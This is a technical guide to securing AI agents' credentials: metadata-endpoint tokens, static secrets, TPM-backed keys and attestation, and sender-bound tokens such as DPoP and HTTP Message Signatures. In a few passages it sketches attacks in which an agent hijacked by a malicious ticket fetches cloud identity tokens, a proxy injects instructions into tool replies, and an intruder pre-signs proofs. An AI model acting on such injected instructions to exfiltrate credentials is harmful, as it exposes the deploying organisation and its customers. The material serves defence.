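Kubernetes puts its token in a file, but a cloud machine usually provides one through its metadata endpoint. On Google Cloud, a program can get a signed identity token without a stored secret by sending the endpoint an ordinary web request. The program chooses the audience, so it can request a token for Anthropic or any other service that accepts Google's identities. An attacker who tricks the agent into sending the request doesn't need a stored secret either.

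Google requires the request to include a particular header, an extra line sent with it. This stops an attacker who can only supply a link, because a link can't add a header. Azure has a similar requirement. AWS's newer version, IMDSv2, requires the program to fetch a session token with a different type of request and then include it in a header. The shop should turn off the older AWS version because it answers plain requests, which link-fetching attacks on AWS usually rely on.

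These defences assume that the attacker controls only the address. Many AI agents can run shell commands or build their own web requests, and a model that follows a malicious ticket can add any header it likes. For such agents the shop needs protection that doesn't depend on the form of the request:

- Run the agent's tools in a sandbox that can't connect to the metadata address, which is usually `169.254.169.254`.
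- Make link-fetching tools check the real destination at the moment they connect, as Perplexity's software did.
- Give the machine's own cloud account as few permissions as possible.
- Let a separate program outside the sandbox exchange the tokens. Claude Tag works this way, and its sandbox never contains the Google credential.

The sandbox does the most to keep a token away from an attacker. Cutting the account's permissions is often quicker and helps even if someone gets around the other measures, but it doesn't prevent theft.

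### Secrets that have only moved

Some setups described as removing static keys still rely on one at an earlier step. WSO2's *Authenticate Agents with their own Agent ID to Claude API* describes a way to call Claude "without any static API keys". The agent logs in to WSO2's identity provider with an Agent ID and an Agent Secret, receives a JWT, and exchanges it for a Claude token. The Agent Secret is a static credential, so anyone who copies it can keep getting new Claude tokens.

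The arrangement is still better than one shared API key, because each agent has its own secret, which never goes to Anthropic. But the shop should list the Agent Secret in its inventory as a static key and protect it like one.

The tutorial also needs changes before it will work. It registers the identity provider at `localhost:9443`, which only the developer's own machine can reach, but Anthropic fetches keys only from public addresses on port 443. The sample code reuses each WSO2 token until a minute before it expires. If those tokens have a `jti`, Anthropic will refuse the second exchange.

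The static client secrets that Red Hat found in agents on its own platform have the same effect as WSO2's approach, and authentik's *Integrate with Anthropic Workload Identity Federation* tells users to keep the client credentials in a secret store. Unlike Kubernetes and the large clouds, Okta doesn't supply a token to a running program, so the program has to authenticate to Okta first. Anthropic's *Use WIF with Okta* offers a choice between a client secret and a private key, and calls the private key "keyless".

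That label is misleading, since a private key in a file is as easy to copy as a password. The private key is still the better choice, because the agent never sends it to Okta and the shop can later move it into hardware. An agent that already runs on a large cloud may not need Okta for this, because it can present the cloud's token directly to Anthropic.

An engineer can test for a hidden secret by copying the agent's program, settings and environment variables to a computer outside the platform, waiting until any copied tokens have expired, and starting the agent there. If it can still log in to Claude, one of the copied files or settings contains a static secret. An agent that relies on Kubernetes or a metadata endpoint should fail, because the new computer can't supply the first token the agent needs.

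## Keeping the private key in hardware

A private key in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as a password, so the support agent's key is safer in a trusted platform module (TPM), the security chip in most servers and laptops. But a TPM can also create keys that are easy to export, so whoever issues the agent's certificate has to check that the agent's key isn't one of them.

### Creating a key inside a TPM

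*tpm keys*, a programming guide that calls TPMs "ridiculously complex", walks through the usual procedure. For the support agent, it works like this:

1. A setup program asks the TPM for a new signing key and lists the rules the key must follow.
2. The TPM generates the key pair.
3. The TPM returns the public key, along with the private key in encrypted form. Only the TPM has the key that decrypts it.
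4. The program saves both on disk.
5. When the agent needs a signature, its software loads both files into the TPM. The TPM decrypts the private key internally, signs the data and returns the signature.

The private key is stored in a file, encrypted with a key that the TPM derives from a secret seed. The seed never leaves the TPM, so a thief who copies the whole disk can't use the private key without the chip. The TPM can derive the same encrypting key after a restart, so the file still works.

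The rules in step 1 are called attributes. Four of them matter here:

| Attribute | Meaning | Setting for the agent's key |
|---|---|---|
| `fixedTPM` | The key can't move to another TPM | On |
| `fixedParent` | The key can't move under a different encrypting key | On |
| `sensitiveDataOrigin` | The TPM created the key, and nobody imported it | On |
| `restricted` | The key signs only the TPM's own statements, not outside data | Off |

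Without the first two, a TPM can release a private key unencrypted, as *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) showed. The researchers studied 78 versions of TPM firmware and wanted to examine the private keys, so they created keys that allowed duplication and requested duplicates with encryption turned off. These were real TPMs working as designed, so knowing that a key came from a TPM doesn't prove that nobody has a copy.

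### The maker's certificate

A remote issuer can't inspect the chip directly, so it needs evidence that a real TPM is there. Each TPM has an endorsement key that identifies it. The manufacturer may sign a certificate for this key and store the certificate in the chip, which lets an issuer that trusts the manufacturer recognise the TPM.

Some TPMs have no such certificate. *SPIRE TPM Plugin* (2022), an add-on for SPIRE, also accepts a list of known endorsement keys. The shop could record each server's key when the server arrives. That takes more work, but it keeps out genuine TPMs that belong to others.

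Trusting the certificate means trusting the factory, because the chip may not have generated its own endorsement key. The TPM standard originally required it to, but later versions let manufacturers generate the key elsewhere and load it into the chip. Generating an RSA key on a chip takes an unpredictable amount of time, so a whole production batch has to wait for the slowest chip. Svenda and colleagues found endorsement keys from Infineon and Nuvoton that the chips almost certainly hadn't generated themselves. STMicroelectronics' certification documents describe the same practice.

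If a manufacturer kept a copy of a chip's endorsement key and someone stole it, the thief could impersonate the chip and get a certificate for a key held in ordinary software. They still couldn't extract the support agent's private key.

### The issuer's challenge

Most endorsement keys can only decrypt, so an issuer usually can't test a TPM by having its endorsement key sign a random number. *tpm keys* says this is for privacy, because the endorsement key stays the same for the life of the device. *Decrypt only EK* explains that the issuer can instead encrypt a secret that only the right TPM can decrypt.

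The procedure uses a second key, the attestation key, which can sign statements about other keys in the same TPM:

1. The TPM creates an attestation key. The machine sends the issuer its public part and attributes, along with the endorsement key's public part and certificate.
2. The issuer checks the certificate and the attributes. It rejects an attestation key that someone could export or might have imported.
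3. The issuer encrypts a random secret for the endorsement key and ties it to the attestation key's name. The name is a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the key's public part and attributes.
4. The TPM decrypts the secret only if it also holds the attestation key with exactly that name.
5. The machine returns the secret, and the issuer now trusts the attestation key.
6. The TPM creates the agent's signing key, and the attestation key signs a statement of the new key's name.
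7. The issuer checks the statement and the new key's attributes, then signs a certificate for `support-agent`.

A key's name depends on its attributes, so an attacker who describes an exportable key as fixed changes its name and fails the check. Google's *Credential Activation* explains that a successful challenge proves the new key's properties and that the key is in the same TPM as the endorsement key. According to Microsoft's *Key Attestation*, the issuer can then trust that any use of the attested private key happens inside that TPM.

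The challenge doesn't show whether the machine is running the right software. An intruder who has taken over the server can pass the challenge by forwarding the issuer's messages to the TPM.

### Releasing a key only after an approved start

A TPM can also record what software the machine loaded as it started. It has 24 registers for this, numbered 0 to 23, which wolfSSL's *wolfTPM (TPM 2.0)* calls Platform Configuration Registers. Before each stage of the start-up hands over to the next, it sends the TPM a hash of the next program. The TPM combines that hash with what is already in the register:

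**new value = hash(old value followed by the program's hash)**

Loading a different program, or the same programs in a different order, produces a different final value. Malicious software that loads later can add to the record, but it can't restore the approved value.

The shop could use this record to control when the TPM decrypts data or signs with a key. In sealing, which *simTPM* (2019) describes, the TPM encrypts data together with a policy and later decrypts it only if the TPM's state satisfies that policy. The shop could also attach the policy to a signing key, so that the TPM signs with that key only if the registers have the approved values.

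The second method, setting a policy on the signing key, is better for an agent's identity because the key stays in the TPM even after an approved start. Unsealing a private key puts it in the machine's ordinary memory, where an intruder can copy it.

Software updates make this harder to run. A new operating system kernel has a new hash, so a key tied to the old value stops working after the next restart. The shop can instead have the TPM accept any policy signed with the shop's release key, and sign a new policy before each update. wolfSSL includes an example of this for sealed data. Testing an update on one server first makes sense, because a mistake could lock every agent out at once.

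The check covers only the programs that someone arranged to measure. If the record stops at the kernel, a modified copy of the support agent passes. An agent manipulated by a malicious ticket also passes, because the ticket changes what the model does without changing any program.

### What each kind of hardware protects

| Hardware | Where the private key is | Who can't normally copy it | Whom the organisation must trust |
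|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete TPM | A separate chip | Software on the machine, including the operating system | The chip's manufacturer |
| Firmware TPM | Protected firmware in the main processor | Software on the machine | The processor's manufacturer |
| Virtual TPM | Software the cloud provider runs beneath the virtual machine | Software inside the virtual machine | The cloud provider |
| Hardware security module (HSM) | A separate device, often shared over a network | The programs that request signatures | The HSM's manufacturer and whoever controls access to it |
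| Secure enclave | A protected part of a laptop or phone | Apps and usually the main operating system | The device's manufacturer |
| Confidential virtual machine | The virtual machine's encrypted memory | The provider's staff and other customers | The processor's manufacturer and all software inside the virtual machine |

A discrete TPM communicates with the main processor over exposed wires, so someone who can open the machine may be able to intercept the traffic. A firmware TPM avoids this because it is inside the processor. SiSoftware's *What is a Crypto-Processor (TPM)?* says Intel's firmware TPM runs on the Management Engine, a small internal processor. Exposed wires matter less for a server in a locked data centre than for a laptop that could be lost.

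Discrete TPMs have had more outside scrutiny than firmware TPMs. Svenda and colleagues found 85 security certification documents for the current TPM standard, almost all for discrete chips and none for Intel's or AMD's firmware TPMs. They also tested TPMs built into the processor package as dedicated hardware, and one AMD version generated RSA keys suspiciously fast. The researchers suggest it might generate them outside the protected area, but they couldn't confirm this through external testing.

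An HSM prevents a key from being copied but doesn't necessarily tie it to the agent's machine. If the shop creates a signing key in a cloud provider's HSM and lets the support agent's cloud account use it, a thief who copies that account's temporary credentials may be able to request signatures from anywhere. Restricting requests to the shop's own network helps, as does requiring attestation.

A secure enclave suits a coding agent on a developer's laptop. Apps can often require a fingerprint before the enclave signs, but an agent that works overnight can't use that option.

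A confidential virtual machine protects against a different attacker, the cloud provider. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the provider can't read it, and signs a report of what software the virtual machine started with. But the agent's private key is in that memory, and an intruder inside the virtual machine can read it as easily as on any other machine. To guard against both, the shop also needs something inside the protected environment that signs for the agent without giving it the key.

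### What "hardware-bound" means in the cloud

On an ordinary cloud virtual machine, a "hardware-bound" key is usually bound to the provider's software. The provider's hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, emulates a TPM for the agent to use. The provider can also vouch for this virtual TPM. On Google Cloud, for example, a program can fetch its endorsement certificate through a Google API.

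An intruder in the agent's virtual machine still can't copy the key, which prevents the kind of theft that React2Keys carried out on thousands of servers. But someone who controls the hypervisor might be able to copy it. Most organisations can probably accept this risk, because they already trust the provider with the agent's memory and data. They should record the key as "virtual TPM" in an audit, because "TPM" alone suggests a physical chip.

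*Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension* (Weeks, Mallaya and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. With a TPM or HSM, the manufacturer can guarantee that the key can't leave the hardware, while other attestations rely on a hypervisor or an operating system. The document tells issuers to consider who is making the guarantee before accepting it.

An organisation that can't trust its provider this far could rent a physical server with its own TPM or use a confidential virtual machine. If it uses a confidential virtual machine, it should ask whether the virtual TPM runs inside the encrypted memory or in the provider's hypervisor, because encrypting the agent's memory doesn't protect the keys of a TPM in the hypervisor from the provider.

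### Getting hardware-backed identities to agents

#### SPIRE's machine check

SPIRE's `tpm_devid` check of a machine's security chip (TPM) requires a device certificate that the organisation has already issued for a key in that chip (SPIFFE, *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference*).

SPIRL's *TPM Device Identity*, which documents a commercial product based on SPIFFE, describes the check in detail. SPIRL's helper program on the machine has to provide three proofs:

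1. The TPM creates a new attestation key and uses it to certify that the device key is in the same chip.
2. The device key signs a random value from the server.
3. The TPM decrypts a secret tied to its endorsement key and the new attestation key.

A device certificate copied to another machine fails because that machine's TPM doesn't hold the matching key. The server abandons any attempt that takes more than five minutes. SPIRL also offers a simpler check that uses only the endorsement key, which avoids issuing a certificate for each machine. Device certificates take more work, but the organization can choose the name in each one and revoke it.

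The server's settings determine whether a virtual TPM passes. SPIRL rejects a software TPM unless the administrator has listed its endorsement key or trusts the authority that signed its certificate. An administrator who trusts a cloud provider's authority therefore accepts virtual TPMs, perhaps without realising it.

After the check, the machine's identity depends on the TPM, but the agents' keys usually don't. SPIRE's helper normally creates a separate software key for each agent and delivers it with a short-lived certificate. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses TPMs with SPIRE even if every agent's private key is in ordinary memory.

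#### Certificates with device attestation

Many websites get their certificates automatically through a protocol called ACME. The draft by Weeks and colleagues, dated 10 August 2026, extends it so that an issuer can check a device's hardware. The issuer sends a random value, and the device returns an attestation that includes it. The issuer then checks three things:

- An authority it trusts produced the attestation.
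- The key in the attestation is the one in the certificate request.
- The device in the attestation is the one in the order.

The draft lets the details of verification vary by type of hardware. It also lets an issuer accept a different kind of proof from devices that can't attest. This is useful while a company finds out how many of its machines have working TPMs, but until the company turns this option off, a certificate from that issuer doesn't show that the key is in hardware.

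The draft isn't yet a standard and expires in February 2027 unless the IETF renews or approves it. Keyfactor's *ACME device-attest-01 challenge PoC* describes only partial, proof-of-concept support for Apple devices and TPMs in EJBCA, the company's certificate software.

Some software also keeps running without a TPM. EVE-OS is an operating system for devices outside data centres, and its *TPM Manager* switches to software methods if the TPM is missing or fails its checks. This keeps the device running, but the shop should set up an alert for the switch. Otherwise, a broken TPM could leave the device using a software key instead of a hardware key without anyone noticing.

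#### Cloud services that require attestation

Some cloud key services release a secret only to an attested environment. AWS's key management service can refuse to decrypt data unless the request comes from an approved program running in a Nitro Enclave, an isolated part of a virtual machine. It encrypts the response so that only that enclave can read it. Azure's secure key release feature sends an exportable key from a vault to a confidential environment that passes attestation.

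Both services stop a thief who has only the agent's cloud token, because the thief can't produce the attestation. But once a service releases the secret, the secret is in the environment's memory. If the approved program is the whole agent, with a shell and a web browser, anyone who hijacks the agent may be able to read the secret. The approved program should therefore be a small one that signs requests for the agent.

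#### Agent platforms

Hardware-backed keys made for AI agents are at an early stage. ScrambleID's *What Is AI Agent Identity?* describes a separate key pair for each agent, created and kept in a TPM, an HSM or similar hardware. This is a marketing page from a company that sells identity software, so a buyer should ask which hardware each agent would use and how an outside service could check it.

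Standards work is no further along. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), an individual draft from May, proposes agent identities tied to security hardware where available, and counts virtual TPMs as hardware. At a 2026 workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, the chip maker NXP listed agent attestation and rules for releasing credentials as candidates for future standards.

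Proving which agent program is running is harder than proving where a key is stored. Slides from a talk at the *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* list this as an unsolved problem, because no standard yet provides hardware-backed proof of an agent's code.

### Fifty calls a second

TPMs are slow because their designers aimed for security and low cost. wolfSSL, which makes encryption software, timed ten discrete TPMs. These are the results for five of them, using ECDSA P-256, a common type of signature:

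| TPM | Time per signature | Signatures per second | Share of 50 calls it could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nations NS350 | 17 ms | 59 | All |
| STMicroelectronics ST33KTPM2XSPI | 25 ms | 40 | 79% |
| Infineon SLB9672 | 36 ms | 28 | 56% |
| Infineon SLB9670 | 69 ms | 15 | 29% |
| Nuvoton NPCT650 | 190 ms | 5 | 11% |

If an agent made 50 calls a second and signed each one, only one of the ten chips, the NS350, could keep up. With the Infineon SLB9672, the queue of calls waiting to be signed would grow by 22 every second. After a minute, it would hold about 1,300 calls, and a new call would wait about 47 seconds to be signed.

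Even the NS350 would be busy 84% of the time. If calls arrived at random, each would wait an average of 44 milliseconds before the chip started on it and finish after about 61 milliseconds in total. RSA signatures with 2,048-bit keys are slower, taking 52 to 541 milliseconds on the same ten chips. Firmware TPMs are often faster, but Svenda and colleagues found large differences between versions, so the shop should time its own.

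With mutual TLS, the TPM's signing speed usually doesn't matter unless an agent constantly opens new connections or has to sign every request. The agent signs once when it opens a connection and can then send thousands of calls through it.

#### The usual design

An ordinary processor can make thousands of these signatures a second. The usual solution is therefore to let the TPM vouch for a short-lived software key:

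1. The agent creates a new key pair in ordinary memory.
2. The TPM signs a request that contains the new public key and a random value from the issuer.
3. The issuer checks the TPM's signature and signs a ten-minute certificate for the new key.
4. The agent signs its calls with the software key, and starts again with a new key after eight minutes.

The agent makes 24,000 calls in eight minutes, but the TPM signs only once in that time. Signing takes 36 milliseconds on the SLB9672 and 190 milliseconds on the slowest chip tested.

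An intruder can, however, copy the software key from memory. The copy works on any computer until the certificate expires two to ten minutes later (six on average). A service that receives a call can verify that the issuer recently checked a TPM, but not that the TPM signed the call. If the agent exchanges its certificate for a bearer token, as it might to reach a model provider, a thief can copy the token too.

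The shop can use different methods for different tasks. The support agent could use the software key to read tickets and the TPM key to approve refunds. Even the slowest chip can sign five refunds a second, so the extra protection would add almost no delay.

### Several agents on one chip

A TPM identifies a machine, not the program requesting a signature. If the stock agent and the support agent run on the same server, the chip can hold a separate key for each, but it can't determine by itself which agent is using which key.

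The operating system has to stop each agent from using the other's key. wolfSSL notes that on Linux, using the TPM normally requires administrator rights, though an administrator can also give access to a group of users. If both agents are in that group, each can use any key whose encrypted file it can read, unless the key has a further restriction. The shop should therefore run the agents as different users and let each read only its own key file.

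Other restrictions don't help as much. A TPM key can have a password, but storing that password for an unattended agent brings back the "secret zero" problem. A rule based on the machine's start-up record can't distinguish between the agents, because the record is the same for both.

A better arrangement gives only SPIRE's helper access to the TPM. The agents get their certificates from the helper, so they don't need the chip. In Kubernetes, the shop should connect the TPM device only to the helper's container. An intruder with full control of the operating system could still get every agent's certificate, so agents should share a server only if the shop could tolerate all of them being compromised at once.

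For stronger separation, each agent can have its own virtual machine with its own virtual TPM. The hypervisor then keeps the keys apart, even if an intruder has administrator rights in one of the virtual machines. This is probably worth the overhead if one agent reads messages from strangers and another can make payments.

The certificates should also contain the agents' names instead of the chip's serial number. Weeks and colleagues recommend names such as SPIFFE IDs for programs that use mutual TLS, and using hardware attestation only as a check before the issuer signs the certificate. If the database tied permissions to the chip, the stock agent would get the support agent's permissions too, and both would lose access when the shop replaced the server.

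## Making a stolen token useless without the agent's key

Suppose the support agent keeps its private key in a TPM and uses the key to get a token for the payment service. If the service accepts that token from anyone, a thief who finds a copy in a log can issue refunds without the key. The key protects the token only if the service requires proof, with every request, that the sender holds the key.

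A "bound" or "sender-constrained" token works only for a caller that proves it holds the agent's private key. The identity provider puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key or certificate in the token, so the service can check that the caller's key matches. The agent can give this proof once per connection or once per request.

### Binding a token to a certificate

With mutual TLS, the agent already proves that it holds its key when it opens a connection. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, tie the token to that proof. Their standard, also known as RFC 8705, works like this:

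1. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the identity provider and asks for a token.
2. The provider hashes the agent's certificate and puts the hash in the token.
3. The agent opens a mutual TLS connection to the payment service with the same certificate, and sends the token.
4. The payment service hashes the certificate from the connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it refuses the request.

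A thief who copies a token can connect with their own certificate, but its hash won't match the one tied to the token. Copying the agent's certificate doesn't help either, because opening the connection requires a signature made with the agent's private key.

The payment service doesn't need to trust whoever issued the certificate. The identity provider's signature protects the hash inside the token, so even a certificate the agent signed itself works. This makes the method easier to use with an outside company, which may not want to trust the shop's certificate authority.

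It also suits slow chips, because the agent signs once per connection.

Renewal is more awkward because the hash covers the whole certificate, so a new certificate makes the old token useless even if the key stays the same. If the agent replaces its certificate every eight minutes, as in the design where a TPM vouches for short-lived software keys, a 20-minute token works for at most eight minutes. The agent's software has to fetch a new token with every new certificate, or the payment service will refuse its next connection.

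The payment service also has to ask for the certificate before it sees the token, because the agent sends the token only after the connection is set up. Campbell and colleagues expect a service to either require certificates from everyone or put the protected functions at a separate address.

#### Proxies that end the connection

Many services run behind a load balancer or another proxy that decrypts incoming traffic and opens a new connection to the server. The agent's certificate isn't part of that new connection, so the server can't compare it with the token. Campbell and colleagues leave each organisation to decide how to pass the certificate safely from the proxy to the server.

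*Client-Cert Header draft* (Campbell, April 2020) proposed a standard header for passing a client's certificate from a proxy to the server behind it, and became RFC 9440 in 2023. The proxy has to delete any such header that arrives from outside, and the server has to refuse connections that bypass the proxy. Otherwise, a thief could write the agent's certificate into the header.

A proxy on the agent's side is harder to deal with. Some organisations use one to decrypt and inspect everything their agents send. The proxy doesn't have the agent's private key, so it can't prove to the payment service that it holds the key, and the service rejects a certificate-bound token. The organisation has to exempt that connection from inspection or use a method that puts the proof in the request itself.

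### Signing each request with DPoP

The best-established way to make a stolen token useless without the agent's key is DPoP, defined in RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) designed it partly for web and mobile apps, where mutual TLS is inconvenient, but a server-side agent can use it too.

The agent signs a small document, called a proof, and sends it with its request for a token. The identity provider then puts a hash of the agent's public key in the token. For Lena's refund, the token might look like this, with the long hash shortened:

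```json
{
  "sub": "lena@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "aud": "payments",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "exp": 1796470200,
  "cnf": { "jkt": "9hTq4Lw2..." }
}
```

The only new field is `cnf`, short for confirmation. It contains `jkt`, the hash of the agent's public key.

To issue the refund, the agent sends the token in one header and a fresh proof in another. The proof includes the agent's public key and these fields, all of which the agent signs:

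```json
{
  "jti": "k7Qw2ZbN0xTe5RfA",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.shop.example/refunds",
  "iat": 1796469720,
  "ath": "fM3cYd81...",
  "nonce": "b2VxT9..."
}
```

The `jti` field is a random serial number, `htm` is the request's HTTP method, and `htu` is the request's address without anything after a question mark. The agent records the time in `iat` and a hash of the token in `ath`. The optional `nonce` is a value that the payment service chose and sent to the agent earlier.

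#### The server's checks

The standard lists twelve checks on the proof. The payment service may run them in any order, but must confirm all of these:

1. The request has only one DPoP header.
2. The header contains a single, properly formed JWT.
3. The proof has every required field.
4. Its type is `dpop+jwt`, so nobody can substitute a JWT that the agent signed for another purpose.
5. It uses a public-key signature algorithm that the service accepts.
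6. The signature matches the public key in the proof.
7. The proof doesn't contain a private key.
8. `htm` matches the request's method.
9. `htu` matches the request's address.
10. If the service supplied a nonce, the proof contains it.
11. The proof is recent enough.
12. `ath` matches the token, and the hash of the proof's public key matches `jkt`.

A thief who has the token and their own key pair can produce a valid signature and pass every check except the last, which compares the signing key with the key the token is bound to. A service that verified the signature but skipped that comparison would look secure in ordinary tests and still accept stolen tokens.

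The payment service must also check the token itself, including its issuer, its permissions and its expiry time.

### What a thief can still try

#### Sending the token from another machine

A copied token fails check 12 if the thief signs a proof with another key. The thief could instead omit the proof and send the token as an ordinary bearer token. According to Fett and colleagues, a service that accepts both bearer and key-bound tokens must reject a key-bound token sent this way, because otherwise the thief could bypass the binding.

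#### Replaying the whole request

If the thief copies the complete request, they also get a valid proof. They might copy it from a proxy that decrypts traffic or from a debugging log that records headers. The payment service can limit this by accepting each proof for only a few seconds or minutes and by refusing any proof whose serial number it has already seen. Refusing repeats is hard when several servers handle requests and don't share a list of used numbers.

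The proof doesn't cover the body of the request, so the thief can replay it with a different order number or change a €20 refund to €2,000. An attacker who controls a proxy could block the agent's request and send only the altered version, which would pass the serial-number check because the payment service hasn't received that number before.

The serial-number check can also block the agent's own retries. If a network fault causes a request to fail and the agent resends it with the same proof, the service may refuse the retry, so the agent should sign a new proof for every attempt.

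#### Signing proofs in advance

The agent sets the time in the proof, so an intruder who controls the agent for a few seconds can have its chip sign future-dated proofs and take them away. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who does this on a bank computer, then uses the proofs elsewhere to get around the bank's controls.

Suppose the token has eight minutes left and the payment service accepts a proof for 60 seconds after its timestamp. If the service doesn't check for reuse, eight proofs dated a minute apart would cover the token's remaining life, and an Infineon SLB9672 TPM can sign them in about 0.3 seconds. If the service accepts each proof only once, the intruder needs one per refund, but the same chip could sign about 1,700 in a minute.

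These proofs work only with the token whose hash they contain, so they become useless when that token expires. The intruder might use another stored proof to obtain a new token, but can't have prepared proofs for a token that didn't exist yet. This is a good reason to keep bound tokens short-lived.

A nonce gives stronger protection. The payment service picks an unpredictable value and refuses proofs that don't include it. If the service changes the value every minute and soon stops accepting the old one, proofs the intruder made in advance for later minutes won't work, because the intruder couldn't have known the later values. The first request takes an extra exchange because the service has to refuse it and send the value. After that, the service can include the next value in a successful reply.

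The shop should require a nonce for refunds. Short-lived tokens and a short limit on the age of proofs are probably enough for reading tickets.

### Signing more of the request

Two drafts from the IETF's WIMSE group offer alternatives for calls between programs. Both use a workload identity token, a signed document that contains the agent's name and public key. Services must not accept the token unless the caller proves it holds the matching private key.

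| Method | What the proof covers | What a malicious proxy could change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound token | The connection | Anything in the request, if the proxy ends the connection | RFC 8705 |
| DPoP | Method, address without the query, access token | Query, body, most headers | RFC 9449 |
| Workload proof token | Address without the query, identity token, other tokens sent with it | Method, query, body, most headers | Draft |
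| HTTP Message Signatures, WIMSE version | Method, path, query, intended recipient, body, identity token | Hostname, headers outside the required list | Draft based on RFC 9421 |

The query is the part of an address after a question mark, such as `?order=5512`.

#### Workload proof tokens

*WIMSE Workload Proof Token* (Campbell and Schwenkschuster, 2026) describes a method similar to DPoP. The agent sends its identity token with a proof containing the intended recipient, an expiry time, a serial number and a hash of the identity token. If the request also includes a token for Lena, the proof contains a hash of that too, so a thief can't combine the agent's proof with another customer-service worker's token.

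The proof leaves out the HTTP method. If the payment service uses the same address to read and to cancel a refund, a thief who captures the proof from a read request might be able to use it to cancel the refund. Campbell and Schwenkschuster warn that the scheme doesn't protect against an actively malicious proxy, because most of the request is unsigned.

The main advantage is simplicity, since the proof is an ordinary JWT. The agent could also attach one to a message in a queue, where there may be no HTTP request to sign. The August 2026 draft also prevents a common weakness in mixed systems by putting the proof in the `Authorization` header, where a bearer token would normally go, and forbidding the service from relying on a bearer token to identify the caller. Earlier drafts used a separate header, so two products may need to support the same draft to work together.

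#### HTTP Message Signatures

RFC 9421 defines how to sign selected parts of an HTTP message, and other documents specify which parts a particular system must sign. *WIMSE Workload-to-Workload Authentication with HTTP Signatures* (Salowey and Sheffer, 2026) specifies them for agents and other programs.

Their October draft requires a signature over the method, path and query. If the request has a body, the agent puts a hash of the body in a header and signs that too. The payment service recomputes the hash from the body it received. Changing the refund from €20 to €2,000 would therefore make the check fail, whereas DPoP wouldn't detect the change.

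The agent signs a value that identifies the intended recipient. It doesn't sign the hostname, because proxies often rewrite it. The payment service must compare the signed value with its own settings, not with the hostname in the request, which an attacker could have changed.

An exact copy of the refund request may still work. Salowey and Sheffer recommend that services store the random value in each signature, but they don't require it, and servers in different places may not share those values. Whatever the signature method, the payment service should also refuse to refund the same order twice.

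The service can also sign its reply, which lets the agent detect whether a malicious proxy has inserted instructions for the model into a tool's reply. The agent has to require a signed reply in its request. Otherwise the proxy can strip the signature without the agent noticing. Salowey and Sheffer acknowledge that signing may be impractical for streamed replies, so it suits tools better than language models, which often send their output a piece at a time.

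Mutual TLS remains an option in the same family of drafts. Salowey and Rosomakho updated their draft, *Workload Authentication Using Mutual TLS* (2026), on 24 October. Mutual TLS is probably the simplest choice for calls within the shop's own network that don't pass through a proxy. For refunds that do pass through a proxy, HTTP Message Signatures protect more than DPoP does, but the shop would have to follow a draft that may still change.

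### Hardt's case against short-lived bearer tokens

The test in Anthropic's zero-trust guide is whether a control makes an attack impossible or merely tedious. In his post of 13 June 2026, Hardt applies this test to the short-lived tokens in the guide's lowest tier and concludes that they make theft only tedious. He calls the expiry time a "throttle" because it limits how long a stolen token is useful but leaves the secret in place.

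He would have the agent sign its requests with a private key that nobody can export, so an attacker has no reusable secret to steal. He also points out that the guide doesn't mention DPoP or any other bound token.

He is right about bearer tokens, since attackers can start using a stolen credential well before a ten-minute token expires.

The guide's middle tier is closer to his position than this criticism suggests, because it calls for mutual TLS. An organisation that already has mutual TLS needs only to put the certificate's hash in its tokens and have each service check that the hash matches the connection's certificate. Without that check, a service may authenticate every connection and still accept a token that belongs to a different agent.

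#### Where the key is stored

As Hardt specifies, his solution depends on nobody being able to export the key. He says HTTP Message Signatures are "exactly this", but a signature doesn't show whether the key is stored in a chip or in a text file.

Programs that use an AWS access key sign each request with the secret part of the key rather than sending it, so someone who sees only the request doesn't learn the secret. Attackers still steal AWS keys in large numbers, as the React2Keys attacker did, because programs keep the secret in files and environment variables.

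| What the thief gets | Short-lived bearer token | Bound token, key in a file | Bound token, key in a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A log containing the token | Can use the token until it expires | Can't use the token | Can't use the token |
| A token sent to a dishonest service | Can use it at any other service that accepts it | Can't use it elsewhere | Can't use it elsewhere |
| All the files on the agent's machine, including the token | Can use the token until it expires | Can use the token, and perhaps get new ones with the key | Can't use the token from another machine |

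Binding a token to the agent's key is useful even when the key is stored in an ordinary file, because tokens often leak through logs and other companies' servers. But it doesn't protect against someone who copies the agent's files, including the key. If the agent also uses that key file to get new tokens, the thief can keep renewing them until someone notices.

None of the three designs stops an intruder who stays on the machine from acting as the agent, because the intruder can get signatures from the chip.

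Most TPMs are also too slow for a busy agent, because DPoP and HTTP Message Signatures need a new signature for every request. The agent would have to sign most requests with a short-lived software key, which a thief could copy from memory. By Hardt's strict reading of the test, that would also count as tedious. The shop can get closer to his standard by reserving the chip's key for mutual TLS connections or for important requests such as refunds.

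### Hardt's alternative, AAuth

Hardt edited the main OAuth 2.0 standard and co-wrote the 2012 standard for using bearer tokens with it, so he is criticising a design he helped create. He is also promoting a replacement, AAuth, a protocol for agents that requires a signature on every request. He is the only author of its July 2026 draft and works at Hellō, an identity service.

In *Software Is Changing*, Hardt says he started the work after adding authorisation to an MCP server and concluding that OAuth was a poor fit. The developers of an ordinary program know in advance which services it will call and can register it with each one, but an agent may choose a service in the middle of a task.

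Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, gives every running agent its own key and an identifier such as `aauth:support@shop.example`. In the simplest case, it works like this:

1. The shop runs an agent provider, which issues the support agent a token that ties its identifier to its public key.
2. The agent calls a courier it has never used before. It sends the token and signs the request with HTTP Message Signatures.
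3. The courier fetches the agent provider's public keys from a standard address on the shop's website, and checks the token and the signature.
4. The courier decides what an agent with that identity may do.

The courier doesn't have to issue an API key or register the agent first. Hardt says SPIFFE doesn't help an agent that has to call services it has no prior relationship with, because SPIFFE works within one organisation's systems.

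Other versions of the protocol add a person's consent. The user chooses a "person server", which can approve access on the user's behalf and identify the user to the courier. The courier may also have its own access server to apply its rules. For longer work, the agent can propose a "mission" in ordinary language, and the person server can evaluate each later access request against that mission.

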